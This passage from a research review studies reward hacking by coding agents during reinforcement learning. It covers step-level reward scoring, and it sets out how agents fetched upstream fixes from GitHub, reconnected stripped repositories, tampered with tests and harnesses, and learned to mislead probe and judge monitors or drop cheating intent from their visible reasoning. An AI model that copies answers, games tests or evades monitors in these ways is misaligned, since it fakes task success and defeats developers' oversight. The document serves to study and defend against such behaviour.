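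A model trained with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward solved 34.63% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt. The new test weights raised this to 35.83%, and adding credit for intermediate steps raised it to 38.30%. On 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which often require changes to several files, the figures were 16.54%, 19.88% and 20.16%, so the step credit added only 0.28 points. But when Xu and colleagues combined the same step credit with a different way of scoring tests, it added 1.10 points on Verified and 2.44 on Pro. They used one training seed throughout, so part of this variation may be chance.

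Like other step scores computed from test results, these would be high for an agent that downloaded the upstream fix. Xu and colleagues disabled the network to prevent such downloads, and replaced the project history with a single commit. Their gains therefore come from agents that could not look up the published fix.

### Scores from the developer's fix

Some training tasks have no tests to run. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on C and C++ projects that failed to compile. The median project had about 308,000 lines of code, and the median fix changed three lines. Code can compile without being correctly repaired, since an agent can delete the faulty code or replace it with an empty function. When the researchers rewarded compilation alone, the compile rate rose early and then fell, and the share of correct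 repairs did not improve.

The main reward gave a patch 0 if it didn't compile, 0.5 if it compiled, and 1 if a large language model also judged it equivalent to the developer's repair. For runs whose patch compiled, the same model scored every tool call from 0 to 1. Calls scored higher for moving toward the repair or finding new information, and lower for viewing the same file repeatedly.

Li and colleagues didn't add these scores to the reward, where they could have changed which run GRPO ranked higher. They used the scores only to divide up the credit within a run:

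weight of a step = its score / the run's average score

If three steps of equal length score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the weights are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. When a run has a negative advantage, the weights reverse, so the weakest step gets the strongest correction. The total weight is the same in both cases.

The team tested the step scores by continuing training from the same checkpoint with and without them. On 400 held-out tasks, accuracy was 0.48 without the scores and 0.53 with them, and the average run fell from 23.50 steps to 17.02. The agent trained with step scores solved 36 tasks that the other failed, and failed 16 that the other solved. If the two agents were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance in about 0.6% of cases. This calculation accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs.

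The same judge model also decided which repairs were correct in the evaluation, so the agent might have learned to write patches that the judge would wrongly accept. Human reviewers checked 400 of its verdicts on patches from four versions of the agent and agreed with 90%. The judge wrongly accepted 24 patches and wrongly rejected 16, with no sign that these errors favoured the agent trained on step scores. After correcting for them, Li and colleagues estimated a slightly larger gap of 6.2 points.

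### Teaching from the answer without showing it

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), by researchers at the National University of Singapore, Microsoft Research Asia and other institutions, also uses the developer's fix, but to build example runs for a smaller model, the student, to imitate. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce every step of an example, without a reward. Usually, a strong model, the teacher, attempts each task, and only the runs that pass are kept as examples. This discards every task the teacher fails (70.2% of tasks with one teacher) and keeps any pointless steps in the passing runs.

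An agent must not look up the upstream fix during a task. Here the trainer uses the fix to judge the agent's steps, and the agent never sees it.

The first stage works backwards from the fix. One model lists what a developer would need to find out or produce before the fix made sense, such as the location of a function, its behaviour when run, a script that reproduces the bug, and a plan. It also names an action that would establish each item. A second model removes any item that gives away the fix or that nobody would have a reason to look for yet. The resulting graphs have a median of 18 items, linked to show which must come first.

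The second stage builds the example run:

1. The teacher, which can't see the fix or the graph, writes two possible continuations of ten steps each.
2. An editing model may replace one step in each continuation to steer it toward an item that is now within reach. The teacher then writes the remaining steps again.
3. The system scores each continuation by how many new items it establishes.
4. Among the continuations that score high enough, the system chooses the shortest, keeps the first half and repeats the process from there.
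5. When the teacher submits a patch, the system keeps the run only if the patch passes the tests.

The score for a single step is:

progress = new items established / items within reach

It drops to zero if the step establishes an item before its prerequisites.

One of the training tasks came from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A function ignored the filter users passed to it, and the developer fixed this by changing one line so that it read filters the way neighbouring functions did. Without help, the teacher searched the wrong part of the program, spent about 100 steps on an elaborate change and broke an existing test. The editing model inserted a single step, a search for how the neighbouring function read its filters. The teacher then opened the helper function on its own and found that the rest of the code used it too. These three discoveries scored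 1/4, 1/5 and 1/4, or 0.70 in total. Another continuation also scored 0.70, but the system kept this one because it was shorter. The run ended with the one-line fix.

The answer can leak into the examples. A teacher model that has been given the fix may open the right file for no visible reason, or name the cause before finding any evidence. A student model that imitates such steps learns to guess with confidence. The graph contains most of the answer. Showing all of it to the two teacher models raised their success rates on the training tasks from 29% to 94% and from 35% to 97%.

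Three safeguards limit the leak. The editing model receives only the item it is steering toward, not the fix or the rest of the graph. A program then rejects any edited step that mentions a file, function or other name that has not yet appeared in the run. A language model without access to the fix then checks whether the earlier output supports the step's reasoning. In the moto task, this check would have rejected an early claim about why the filter failed, because the claim was true but not yet supported. The fix still influences the run somewhat, because the edits direct attention to the right places and the final check relies on a model's judgement.

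The safeguards made a large difference. A 32-billion-parameter student trained by the full method solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.6% for one trained on the teacher's ordinary passing runs. Without the checks on edited steps, the method scored 43.2%. Training on ordinary passing runs matched that score when given about 20% more computing power than the full method used, enough for four attempts at every task.

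Better steps account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers cut the new examples down to the number in the ordinary set, the student scored 42.4%, a gain of 2.8 points. That is only 14 more tasks solved out of 500, with one attempt at each, but scores rose in all eight combinations of student, teacher and benchmark tested. The other 8 points came from having more examples, many of them from tasks the teacher could not solve alone. With a simpler step filter, which ignored steps that led to a tool error, the student scored 40.6%.

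Li and colleagues tried teaching from the answer more directly. They put hints derived from the developer's repair into the model's prompt, and trained the model without hints to match the hinted model's output word by word. Accuracy fell to about 0.35 with one version of this method and 0.36 with another, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training. In the first version, the agent often stopped early and submitted incomplete repairs. They think the method did worse because only a few decisions in a long run determine success, while most of the words the model was matching were file paths, formatting and explanation.

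### Feedback from people using the agent

Developers who use a coding agent also judge its work when they thank it, correct it or give up. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes turning these reactions into training data. Human annotators labeled each stretch of a conversation as positive, neutral or negative. A stretch covers the agent's whole response to a request, which can include many commands, so the feedback is coarser than a score for every step.

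Using these labels to imitate the bad stretches less helped only when the reduction was small. Ordinary imitation of everything averaged 41.8% across three SWE-bench benchmarks. Giving the negative stretches a weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving them out gave 37.2%. The Qwen Team concludes that a response the user disliked still contains much worth learning. For instance, a wrong fix may follow a good search of the code.

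Its second method, Span-KTO, compares the model under training with a fixed reference model. For each stretch, it calculates how much more likely the trained model is to produce that text than the reference model:

score of a stretch = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

Training raises this score for positive stretches and lowers it for negative ones, relative to a running average, and treats neutral stretches as ordinary examples to imitate. This teaches the model to avoid responses that users disliked, whereas giving those responses a lower weight would only make it copy them less strongly.

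Span-KTO raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on Aone-bench, an internal software engineering benchmark, from 14.8% to 28.1%. On an instruction-following benchmark, it scored 67.4%, barely above the 67.0% from reweighting. An agent judge also rated the new model's behavior higher on Verified tasks it failed, especially for wasting less effort and communicating more clearly. Pass rates don't measure these improvements, which could matter to users as much as the extra solved tasks.

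### Penalties that lowered performance

The clearest negative result comes from outside coding. In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to answer questions by querying a large database of facts. The outcome reward, at most 1, measured how well the agent's list of answers matched the correct list. They then tried deducting 0.2 whenever the agent used the name of a relation or type that it had not yet seen in the database's replies, or sent a query that timed out after 300 seconds. They capped deductions at 0.5 per run.

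| Test set (F1 score, which combines precision and completeness) | No penalties | Penalties in the second stage only | Penalties throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 77.2 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| CWQ | 68.3 | 68.0 | 64.9 |
| GrailQA | 80.5 | 78.1 | 73.0 |

The penalties lowered performance on every test set, and lowered it more when they started earlier. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalties discouraged trial and error before the agent had learned which guesses work.

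The size of the deductions makes this plausible. Suppose a question has two correct answers. An agent that returns only those two after three wild guesses earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that never guesses but returns the two correct answers along with two wrong ones earns about 0.66 in the first stage of training, so the worse answer scores higher because of the penalty.

*From Patches to Trajectories* benefits from blocking almost the same behaviour, the use of names that have not yet appeared. But it checks only the steps written by the editing model, which works from clues about the answer, and not the teacher's own guesses. An unsupported name is evidence of a leak if the model writing it has been given clues, but an agent without clues may use one in ordinary exploration.

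### Equal compute and the mixed results

Producing step scores takes resources that a trainer could instead use for more attempts. The studies differ in how fully they account for this.

| Study | Change with step scores | What the comparison held equal | Extra cost of the step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Patches to Trajectories* | +7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified | Computing power for making examples, with about 20% more for the baseline | Included in the comparison |
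| Li and colleagues | +5.0 points on compile errors | Starting checkpoint, tasks and training settings | A large model scores each step of every run that compiles |
| Xu and colleagues | +2.47 points on Verified, +0.28 on Pro | Tasks, number of runs, seed and training settings | 2.35 extra patches to test per run |
| *The Verification Horizon* | +5.6 points on Verified | Compares the best checkpoint from each method | Human labels and a reference model |
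| Chen and colleagues | −2.4 or −7.5 points on GrailQA | Outcome reward and training stages | Very little, since simple rules find the bad steps |

Only *From Patches to Trajectories* counted all the computing power its method used and compared the method with a baseline that had at least as much. Xu and colleagues' comparison is also close to fair, because their extra tests run on ordinary processors and don't require the agent to make new attempts. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the computing power used for judging would have helped as much if used for further training.

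The results were probably mixed partly because the scoring methods used different amounts of information. Hidden tests, the developer's fix and a user's reaction all help show whether the work was good. Chen and colleagues' rule checked only whether a name had appeared before, so it penalized a lucky guess as much as a useless one. Access to the answer can't be the whole explanation, though, because the AppWorld agent did well when trained on error messages, which don't contain the answer either.

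Another likely reason is where the score enters training. Li and colleagues kept the ranking of runs and redistributed credit within each run, and *From Patches to Trajectories* used its scores only to choose examples. The database study subtracted its penalties from the total reward, so one bad guess counted against the whole run. Neither explanation is certain, because no study varied the information available to the scorer separately from where the score was used, and the database task differs from coding in other ways.

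A penalty for looking up a forbidden fix would usually reduce the total reward too, and could do the same kind of damage if the monitor flags ordinary exploration. But an agent can learn to fix bugs without opening the original pull request, whereas guessing at names is part of how an agent learns to search an unfamiliar database.

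## Experiments that stop or penalise looking up the answer

To keep a coding agent from copying published fixes, developers can delete the fixes from the training environment, refuse the agent's requests for them, or reduce its reward when it tries to get them. Teams have used all three methods, often together. Most describe them briefly in a report about something else, and few measure their effect.

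### Removing the answer

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained agents on several kinds of task at once. One kind, called CodeWorld, asks the agent to add a feature to a project from a written specification, and gives a reward only if every required test passes. In one early training run, the agent copied existing reference code in 12.33% of CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. These two figures show how much copying paid:

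(42.84% / 12.33%) / (57.16% / 87.67%) ≈ 5.3

Attempts that involved copying were therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that did not. Over two-fifths of the successes in that run involved copying, so rewarding them taught the agent to copy.

The agents found the code in leftovers from setting up the project, such as build directories, packaged copies and software caches. On SWE-bench tasks they also took fixes from the project history. Zhang and colleagues deleted the build files, the installed copies of the target projects, the duplicate source directories and the history that exposed fixes. They also restored protected test files before grading. They don't report how often agents copied code after these changes, so their figures show how badly a leak can distort training but don't measure how well the deletions worked.

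An environment can also leak the answer through its own messages. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit in which 60 training environments returned some form of the reference solution to the model, most often in feedback text, data attached to a tool's output, or error messages. In one set of tasks, every failed submission returned the name and result of each hidden test. The developers reduced this feedback to correctness, scores and counts.

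Deleting local copies of the fix doesn't remove copies on the internet. After cleaning the project history in one set of tasks, the developers of Avalon-M1 audited 66 sessions and found that the agent had fetched the repository or the pull request's changes from GitHub in 24. In another set, 11 of the 19 full rewards came from runs that fetched material over the network. These samples are small, but they suggest that an agent that can't find the fix locally will often get it online.

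Deletion can also break the task. Some projects compute their version number from the labels in their Git history, so deleting every label may stop the project from building. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes keeping the labels on older commits and deleting only what came after the base commit. The developers also scanned the full trajectories for attempts to fetch the fix from outside, because cleaning the local copy could not prevent them.

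The Chinese company Xiaomi removed leaks most thoroughly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes deleting build logs, leftover patches, compiled files, caches and all project history after the base commit, and cutting the containers off from the network. The developers then ran a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining leaks, starting from examples seen in earlier experiments. It found many routes that the clean-up had missed and that agents had not yet used in training. The developers kept closing these routes and rerunning the hack agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. A stronger agent might still find one, so the team kept checking runs during training.

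### Blocking the request

When it trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen Team began by deleting the links from each local project to its online original, along with branches and tags. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, this was enough at first, but in later stages of reinforcement learning the agents learned to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history again. The team ruled out disabling the network altogether, because agents also have legitimate uses for it.

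Instead, it added a rule to the training environment that blocks any command containing both a repository link and the name of a tool for fetching data over the network. The agent receives a message identifying the prohibited action and can then carry on with the task. This is fairer than an unexplained failure, because the agent learns of the restriction in time to act on it.

Because the rule matches text, it would refuse a harmless request for a documentation file in the blocked repository and miss a request that reached the same fix without naming a repository. The team says its manual inspection of trajectories confirmed that reward hacking had been "effectively eliminated", but doesn't report how many runs it inspected or how much cheating it found. With the rule in place, the average run grew from 50 turns to 130 over training, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on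 long tasks.

Xiaomi's developers kept the third-party packages that each project needs inside the container, so the agent could rebuild the project offline. This casts some doubt on the claim that a network ban is unreasonable, because the agent doesn't need the network to install packages. But it doesn't help an agent that needs to read current documentation, and an agent trained entirely offline gets no practice in telling permitted web pages from forbidden ones.

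Blocking also has a weakness as a training method, because a refused request does not change the score. If an agent requests the upstream fix, is refused, and then solves the task honestly, the run still earns the full reward. GRPO then gives every step in the run the same positive advantage, including the refused request. Training would discourage the request only indirectly, for instance because it uses up a turn and the Qwen Team penalised runs that exceeded the turn limit. The agent could therefore learn to solve tasks honestly but still try to look up the answer first.

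### Penalising the attempt

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team kept its earlier protections and added a monitor that affects the reward. For each run, the training system recorded the agent's commands, network accesses and Git operations, the files it opened and edited, and the final patch.

The monitor searches this record for patterns that suggest the agent accessed the answer. Each pattern specifies the evidence that would appear in the record, the kind of leak it might indicate, and what the training system should do about it. For example, one pattern covers requests for the upstream changes, because the agent could copy the fix from them instead of working it out. Other patterns cover searching for the original pull request, looking up the identifiers of particular commits, and using project data that might reveal the state of the code after the fix.

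When a run matches a high-risk pattern, the training system penalises individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time. The penalty can therefore target the offending part of a run. The Qwen Team doesn't publish the penalty's formula or size.

*MiMo-V2.6* gives a formula for a similar penalty, which Xiaomi used for malformed tool calls. Let A be the advantage of the whole run:

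| | Flagged tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Run with a positive advantage | 0 | αA, with α at least 1 |
| Run with a negative advantage | κA, with κ above 1 | βA, with β at most 1 |

The training system chooses α and β so that the total positive and total negative advantage stay the same, within set limits. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token run has an advantage of +1, and 50 of the tokens are flagged. If the system balanced that run alone, the flagged tokens would get 0 and the other 950 would get about 1.05 each. The malformed call would then get no credit for the run's success.

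This suits a malformed call, which contributes nothing to the patch. It would suit a forbidden lookup less well, because the steps that apply the copied fix would still get full credit for the pass. For lookups, Xiaomi instead uses a model trained as a grader, which examines all the attempts at a task together. If the evidence confirms that an attempt depended on a leaked answer, the system resets its reward to zero before calculating advantages. If two attempts out of eight pass and one of them copied its fix, that attempt gets the same advantage as the six failures. If the only passing attempt copied its fix, every reward in the group becomes zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

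A fixed list of patterns would go out of date as the agent learned new methods, so the Qwen Team updated its list throughout training:

1. After each interval of training, the system samples runs from the current version of the agent. It favours runs that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
2. A reviewer, itself an AI agent, reads these runs and looks for new shortcuts.
3. If a shortcut keeps recurring, the team adds it to the list.
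4. The updated monitor judges the next round of training.

Including runs that passed without a flag is important because any successful cheating that the monitor missed would be among them. But the reviewer can also miss a shortcut, and a new shortcut earns its full reward until a pattern for it is added to the list. The Qwen Team describes how it adds patterns but not how it would find and remove one that flags honest work.

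### What a lookup was worth

Before building the monitor, the Qwen Team looked at seven kinds of behaviour in its automated review of Qwen-Turbo's training runs. The model passed 59.99% of the time overall.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a solution, such as the original patch | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 points |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
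| Searching the project history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Changing the test harness or its settings | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |

The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that cleaning the environment had removed most of the benefit of searching the history or tampering with tests, but that actively searching for the solution still helped. This is plausible, but the table shows only which behaviours occurred alongside passes, not what caused the passes.

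The figure for retrieval could arise even if retrieval had no effect. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 80%, and half are hard, with 40%. The overall pass rate is then 60%. Suppose also that four out of five retrievals happen on easy tasks, perhaps because well-documented bugs are both easier to fix and easier to find online. Runs with a retrieval will then pass 72% of the time (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%).

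The table could also understate the effect. If the agent looks for a published fix mainly after its own attempts have failed, its retrievals will be concentrated on hard tasks. On tasks it would otherwise solve 20% of the time, a 72% pass rate would mean retrieval added 52 percentage points. The low pass rates for tampering are similarly ambiguous, since an agent may tamper with the test settings only when it is already stuck. To separate these explanations, the team would need to compare runs on the same task, or randomly allow retrieval in some runs and block it in others.

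Retrieval accounted for only about 5% of the passes, or 3.1% of all runs (4.32% × 72.34%), compared with the 43% of passes that Zhang and colleagues found in CodeWorld. The difficulty of the tasks may explain much of this difference. When Zhang and colleagues screened the new CodeWorld tasks, the model they used failed all eight attempts on 2,566 of the 3,104 tasks they kept. If honest work rarely succeeds, copying produces a large share of the rewards even when it isn't very common.

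Some of the categories are also broad. The Qwen Team's examples of changing tests include a case where an agent was working on Django, a web framework. The agent had been told not to modify the tests, so it wrote a separate test file to reproduce the bug. Developers do this routinely, although the new file could affect grading if it stayed in the project. The reviewer's categories are wider than the monitor's high-risk patterns, but the example shows that a rule against cheating can cover ordinary debugging.

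### The results on three benchmarks

The Qwen Team compared two versions of Qwen-Turbo, one trained with the monitor and one without. Each cell in the next table lists the figure without the monitor first, then the figure with it. The raw pass rate is the sum of the clean and flagged pass rates.

| Benchmark | Clean pass rate | Flagged pass rate | Raw pass rate | All flagged runs, including failures |
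|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% | 51.49% → 2.13% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% | 31.19% → 1.59% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% | 30.60% → 0.20% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% | 37.76% → 1.31% |

In the monitored model, flagged passes almost disappeared and clean passes rose by about 20 points. *The Verification Horizon* emphasises these results, but the raw pass rate, which is the usual measure, fell on all three benchmarks, from about 68.8% to 61.1% on average.

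The monitored model may still be the better one. If the first model could not have passed any of the flagged tasks without cheating, its success rate on a company's private code would be closer to 40% than to 69%. The monitored model rarely triggered the monitor, so its success rate there should be close to its benchmark score of about 61%, provided the private tasks are similar. Under these assumptions, a company that chose by raw pass rate would pick the worse model.

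But the first model could probably have solved some of those tasks honestly. The clean pass rate counts every flagged pass as a failure, which is reasonable for scoring a benchmark but doesn't measure what the model could do without the lookup. The monitor's effect on honest performance could be anywhere from a gain of 20.3 points, if the first model could have solved none of those tasks, to a loss of 8.3 points (from 68.79% to 60.53%), if it could have solved all of them. The experiment doesn't show where in this range the effect falls.

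Most of the rise in the clean pass rate comes from having more unflagged runs, rather than from passing a larger share of them. On SWE-bench Verified, 48.51% of the first model's runs were unflagged and 36.49% were unflagged and passed, so it passed about 75% of its unflagged runs. The monitored model passed about 66% of its own. The figures were 74% and 67% on Multilingual, and 48% and 50% on Pro. The first model may have looked up answers mainly on harder tasks, in which case its pass rate on unflagged runs would overstate its ability across all tasks. Even so, these figures don't show that the monitor made the agent better at fixing bugs.

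Part of the 20-point gap may also come from the unmonitored model getting worse as it learned to cheat. In the training curves, its clean pass rate drops sharply late in training, while its raw pass rate can stay high. Preventing that decline is a real benefit, but a developer who stopped the unmonitored run earlier might have seen a smaller gap.

### Errors the clean pass rate hides

The same monitor helped to train the second model and classified its passes as clean or not. If the agent learned a shortcut that was not on the monitor's list of patterns, the monitor missed it both when setting the reward and when scoring the benchmark. Training could favour such shortcuts. The flagged pass rate of 0.56% could therefore mean that the agent almost stopped cheating, or that its remaining cheating no longer matched the listed patterns.

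Missed cheating alone could explain the whole 20-point gain only if about a third of the monitored model's clean passes were undetected cheats, assuming that the monitor missed none in the first model. That is a lot for the reviewer to miss, since it looked for new shortcuts after every training interval. A smaller share would still reduce the gain. If one clean pass in ten were an undetected cheat, the true clean pass rate would be about 54.5% instead of 60.5%.

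False alarms also favour the monitored model. Suppose the monitor flags agents for harmlessly looking at old commits. A model trained without the monitor has no reason to avoid this, so some of its honest passes are flagged. The monitored model learns to avoid it, which raises its clean pass rate even though neither model was cheating and the monitored one has given up a useful tool.

The work's appendix on these behaviours defines each one and gives an example, but it does not include an independent audit of the monitor. There are no figures for how many cheating runs the monitor catches or how many honest runs it flags. Human reviewers could estimate both by checking a random sample of runs from the two models, including runs the monitor did not flag.

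Another check would be to test both models with network access disabled and the later commits removed. This would show directly how many bugs each model can fix without looking up the answer. The Qwen Team disabled network access during the tests in a separate experiment in the same work, where models built whole projects from a specification.

### The size of the penalty

The Qwen Team also reports no test of how large its penalty should be. Its experiments with different settings concern other methods, such as learning from user feedback. This gap matters because a penalty that is too small can leave cheating worthwhile, as the earlier inequality shows, while a larger one punishes legitimate work more heavily whenever there is a false alarm.

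Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested strong penalties in a smaller setting. They trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems and prompted it to take shortcuts. In one set-up, they told the model that its only goal was to make the program report that all tests had passed, by any means necessary. The model cheated by changing tests, writing the expected outputs into the code and using similar tricks, but not by looking up a fix.

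Their monitor is a set of small classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes. They trained it to recognise attempts at cheating, whether or not the attempts succeeded. This matters for a penalty because the trainer also wants to discourage failed attempts, such as when an agent deletes one failing test and then fails another. Resetting the reward to zero would not discourage these, because a failed run already scores zero.

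With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model could still produce honest, correct solutions. A separate judge model labelled the results, so this monitor, unlike the Qwen Team's, did not evaluate its own results. The judge was only partly independent of the monitor, because Jiang and colleagues had also trained the monitor on labels from a judge model.

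The experiment is weaker evidence of how often agents would cheat in ordinary training. Without a prompt that encouraged shortcuts, the model took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs. The task also allowed at most three turns, which left little legitimate exploration for a large penalty to discourage. False alarms would do much more harm to a coding agent searching an unfamiliar project.

### Comparing the three responses

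No published experiment trains the same agent on the same tasks with removal, blocking and penalties in turn. The available results come from different models and measure different things.

| Response | What happens to the reward | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the information | A lookup finds nothing, so it cannot produce a pass | Leaks that nobody has found, and copies online | In *Avalon-M1*, the agent still fetched the repository or the changes in 24 of 66 sessions after a clean-up |
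| Block the request | A refused request costs no reward, so training may not discourage it | Requests that the rule does not recognise | The Qwen Team's manual inspection, without counts |
| Penalise the attempt | A flagged lookup earns less than honest work if the penalty is large enough | Missed cheating and false alarms | Flagged passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, by the monitor's own count |

Xiaomi both removed access to answers and penalised looking them up. It isolated the network, searched for leaks, told the agent not to retrieve existing solutions, and set the reward to zero when cheating was confirmed. Before reinforcement learning, it also trained the model on rewritten versions of its own cheating, in which the model notices the mistake and returns to the task. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of runs throughout training. This is a good result, but a grader that requires firm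 evidence doesn't count doubtful cases, and the contribution of each measure is unknown.

Combining the methods makes sense because each covers a weakness in another. Removing leaks reduces the number of cheating runs a monitor has to catch, so fewer go undetected. A monitor can find leaks that were missed, and the developers can then remove them. Blocking with an explanation tells the agent where the limits are, which makes it easier to justify penalising attempts to get around them.

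Removal and blocking change the training environment, but the agent will later work on computers without those restrictions. *SWE-Master* (2026) intercepted attempts to retrieve the fix and returned a warning, both while the model imitated example runs and during reinforcement learning. When the restriction on Git commands was later lifted, the agent's score fell slightly. The paper suggests that blocking had kept the agent from learning to use such shortcuts well, so when it still tried to cheat, it succeeded less often than it did by ordinary debugging.

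The Qwen Team's results are more encouraging on this point. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained without monitoring triggered the monitor in 51.49% of runs, compared with 2.13% for the model trained with penalties. Most of the runs flagged for the first model passed, so the test environment evidently left some forbidden sources within reach. If the monitor's count is roughly right, the penalty changed what the agent did even when the answer was available.

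## What agents learn when a monitor sets the reward

A penalty rewards an agent for not triggering the monitor, whether or not its work is honest. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported an example in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training, they took reward away from a model when its visible reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Cheating fell at first, but with more training the model cheated again and no longer mentioned the intention in its reasoning. The developers therefore lost a useful source of evidence, and the cheating continued.

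### Reasoning and actions

This result is stronger evidence against scoring reasoning than against scoring actions. A model can cheat without writing down that it means to, so the smallest change that avoids a penalty on the text is to leave the intention out, and the cheating is still rewarded. An agent that downloads the upstream fix, however, has to send a request, which the harness records. To avoid a penalty on that record, the agent must either stop downloading the fix, which developers want but can't guarantee, or find a route that the monitor doesn't recognise.

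Scoring actions may also affect the reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Drori and colleagues in which training with monitors that saw only a model's output could also make its reasoning less revealing. The same network produces both, so training that changes one can change the other.

Some of this damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to pass the visible tests on short Python problems while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Further training to make the reasoning informative again made the monitor more useful. It also raised the share of truly correct solutions from 11.2% to 48.6%, so the model had changed its behaviour as well as its explanations. Longer reasoning explained little of the monitor's improvement, since the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating when the researchers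 rewarded length alone.

Another approach is to limit what a monitor can reward. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), part of the reward came from a language-model judge, which an agent could mislead without solving the task. The developers added a program that checks every tool call against fixed rules. A call that breaks a rule scores −1 and any other call scores 0. Since no call earns a positive score, an agent can't collect points by making calls just to satisfy the rules. According to the paper, the rules prevented most of the common ways of gaming the judge.

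### Real monitors and random errors

Wong and colleagues studied penalties in much more detail, over 670 training runs. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and 992 programming problems with the loophole described earlier, which let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Nobody prompted the model to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating. Each condition had ten runs of 400 training steps, with the problems in a different order in each run. The model wrote no visible reasoning, so the monitors judged only its answers.

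The study compared two real monitors, a probe and a judge. The probe was a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Wong and colleagues trained it on examples of deception from other settings. When tested on coding answers, it caught 51% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the rest. The judge was the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with instructions that described reward hacking in general but not this loophole. For comparison, the study also used the simulated monitor described earlier, which makes random errors, at accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%.

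A run counted as cheating if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if correct answers fell below half their starting rate. With a simple penalty from either real monitor, most runs still counted as cheating. The model solved only slightly more problems after training against the judge than before training, and slightly fewer after training against the probe.

The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as, or better than, real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so the models had no pattern to exploit, but training can reinforce whatever kind of answer a real monitor misreads. The models learned to mislead both real monitors. When the probe was the monitor, the internal activity it measured also shifted, but only after cheating had become common.

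A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how many problems the models trained against it would solve. Qwen3 and GLM 5.1 had nearly the same accuracy as judges, at 85.7% and 85.2%, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3. More capable judges generally held up better during training. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse.

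Changing the judge after training doesn't solve the problem. In three training runs against the Qwen3 judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers. A developer who audits a trained agent with a second language model may miss much of what the first one missed.

### How hard the monitor pushes

To study strength, Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor fired, and whether the penalty was fixed or grew with the monitor's suspicion. They measured the combined effect over the first 20 steps, before cheating had emerged:

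monitor's weight = average of |penalty| / (|reward for format| + |reward for correctness|)

A greater penalty weight correlated with fewer cheating runs (−0.65). It also correlated, more weakly (0.24 in absolute value), with more evasion of the probe, as measured by the shift in internal activity. Small or rare penalties failed to stop cheating, without any evasion, because cheating still increased the agent's reward.

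The heaviest penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty grew with suspicion and had twice the weight of the reward for correctness, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem. This happens because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If the monitor penalises most of the group, an unflagged empty answer can score above honest attempts that failed, and training then makes empty answers more common.

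Training a model to avoid a monitor's flags can make the monitor more accurate. In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers early on, although the model never cheated. Over training, the model's internal activity shifted until the flags almost disappeared. The same kind of adaptation hid cheating in other runs, but here it removed false alarms.

Easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, all the runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest, where cheating also took hold about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the runs on the easy set changed the results very little, so easier problems did not merely delay cheating. The effect appeared with monitors too. Agents solve easy problems honestly more often, so honest solutions compete with cheating for reward more often.

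### Better designs on two other tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons together to two tasks outside coding. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could earn more reward by inventing details. The improved designs used more sensitive monitors and easier problems. The design with a judge also used a more capable one, while the design with a probe discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them.

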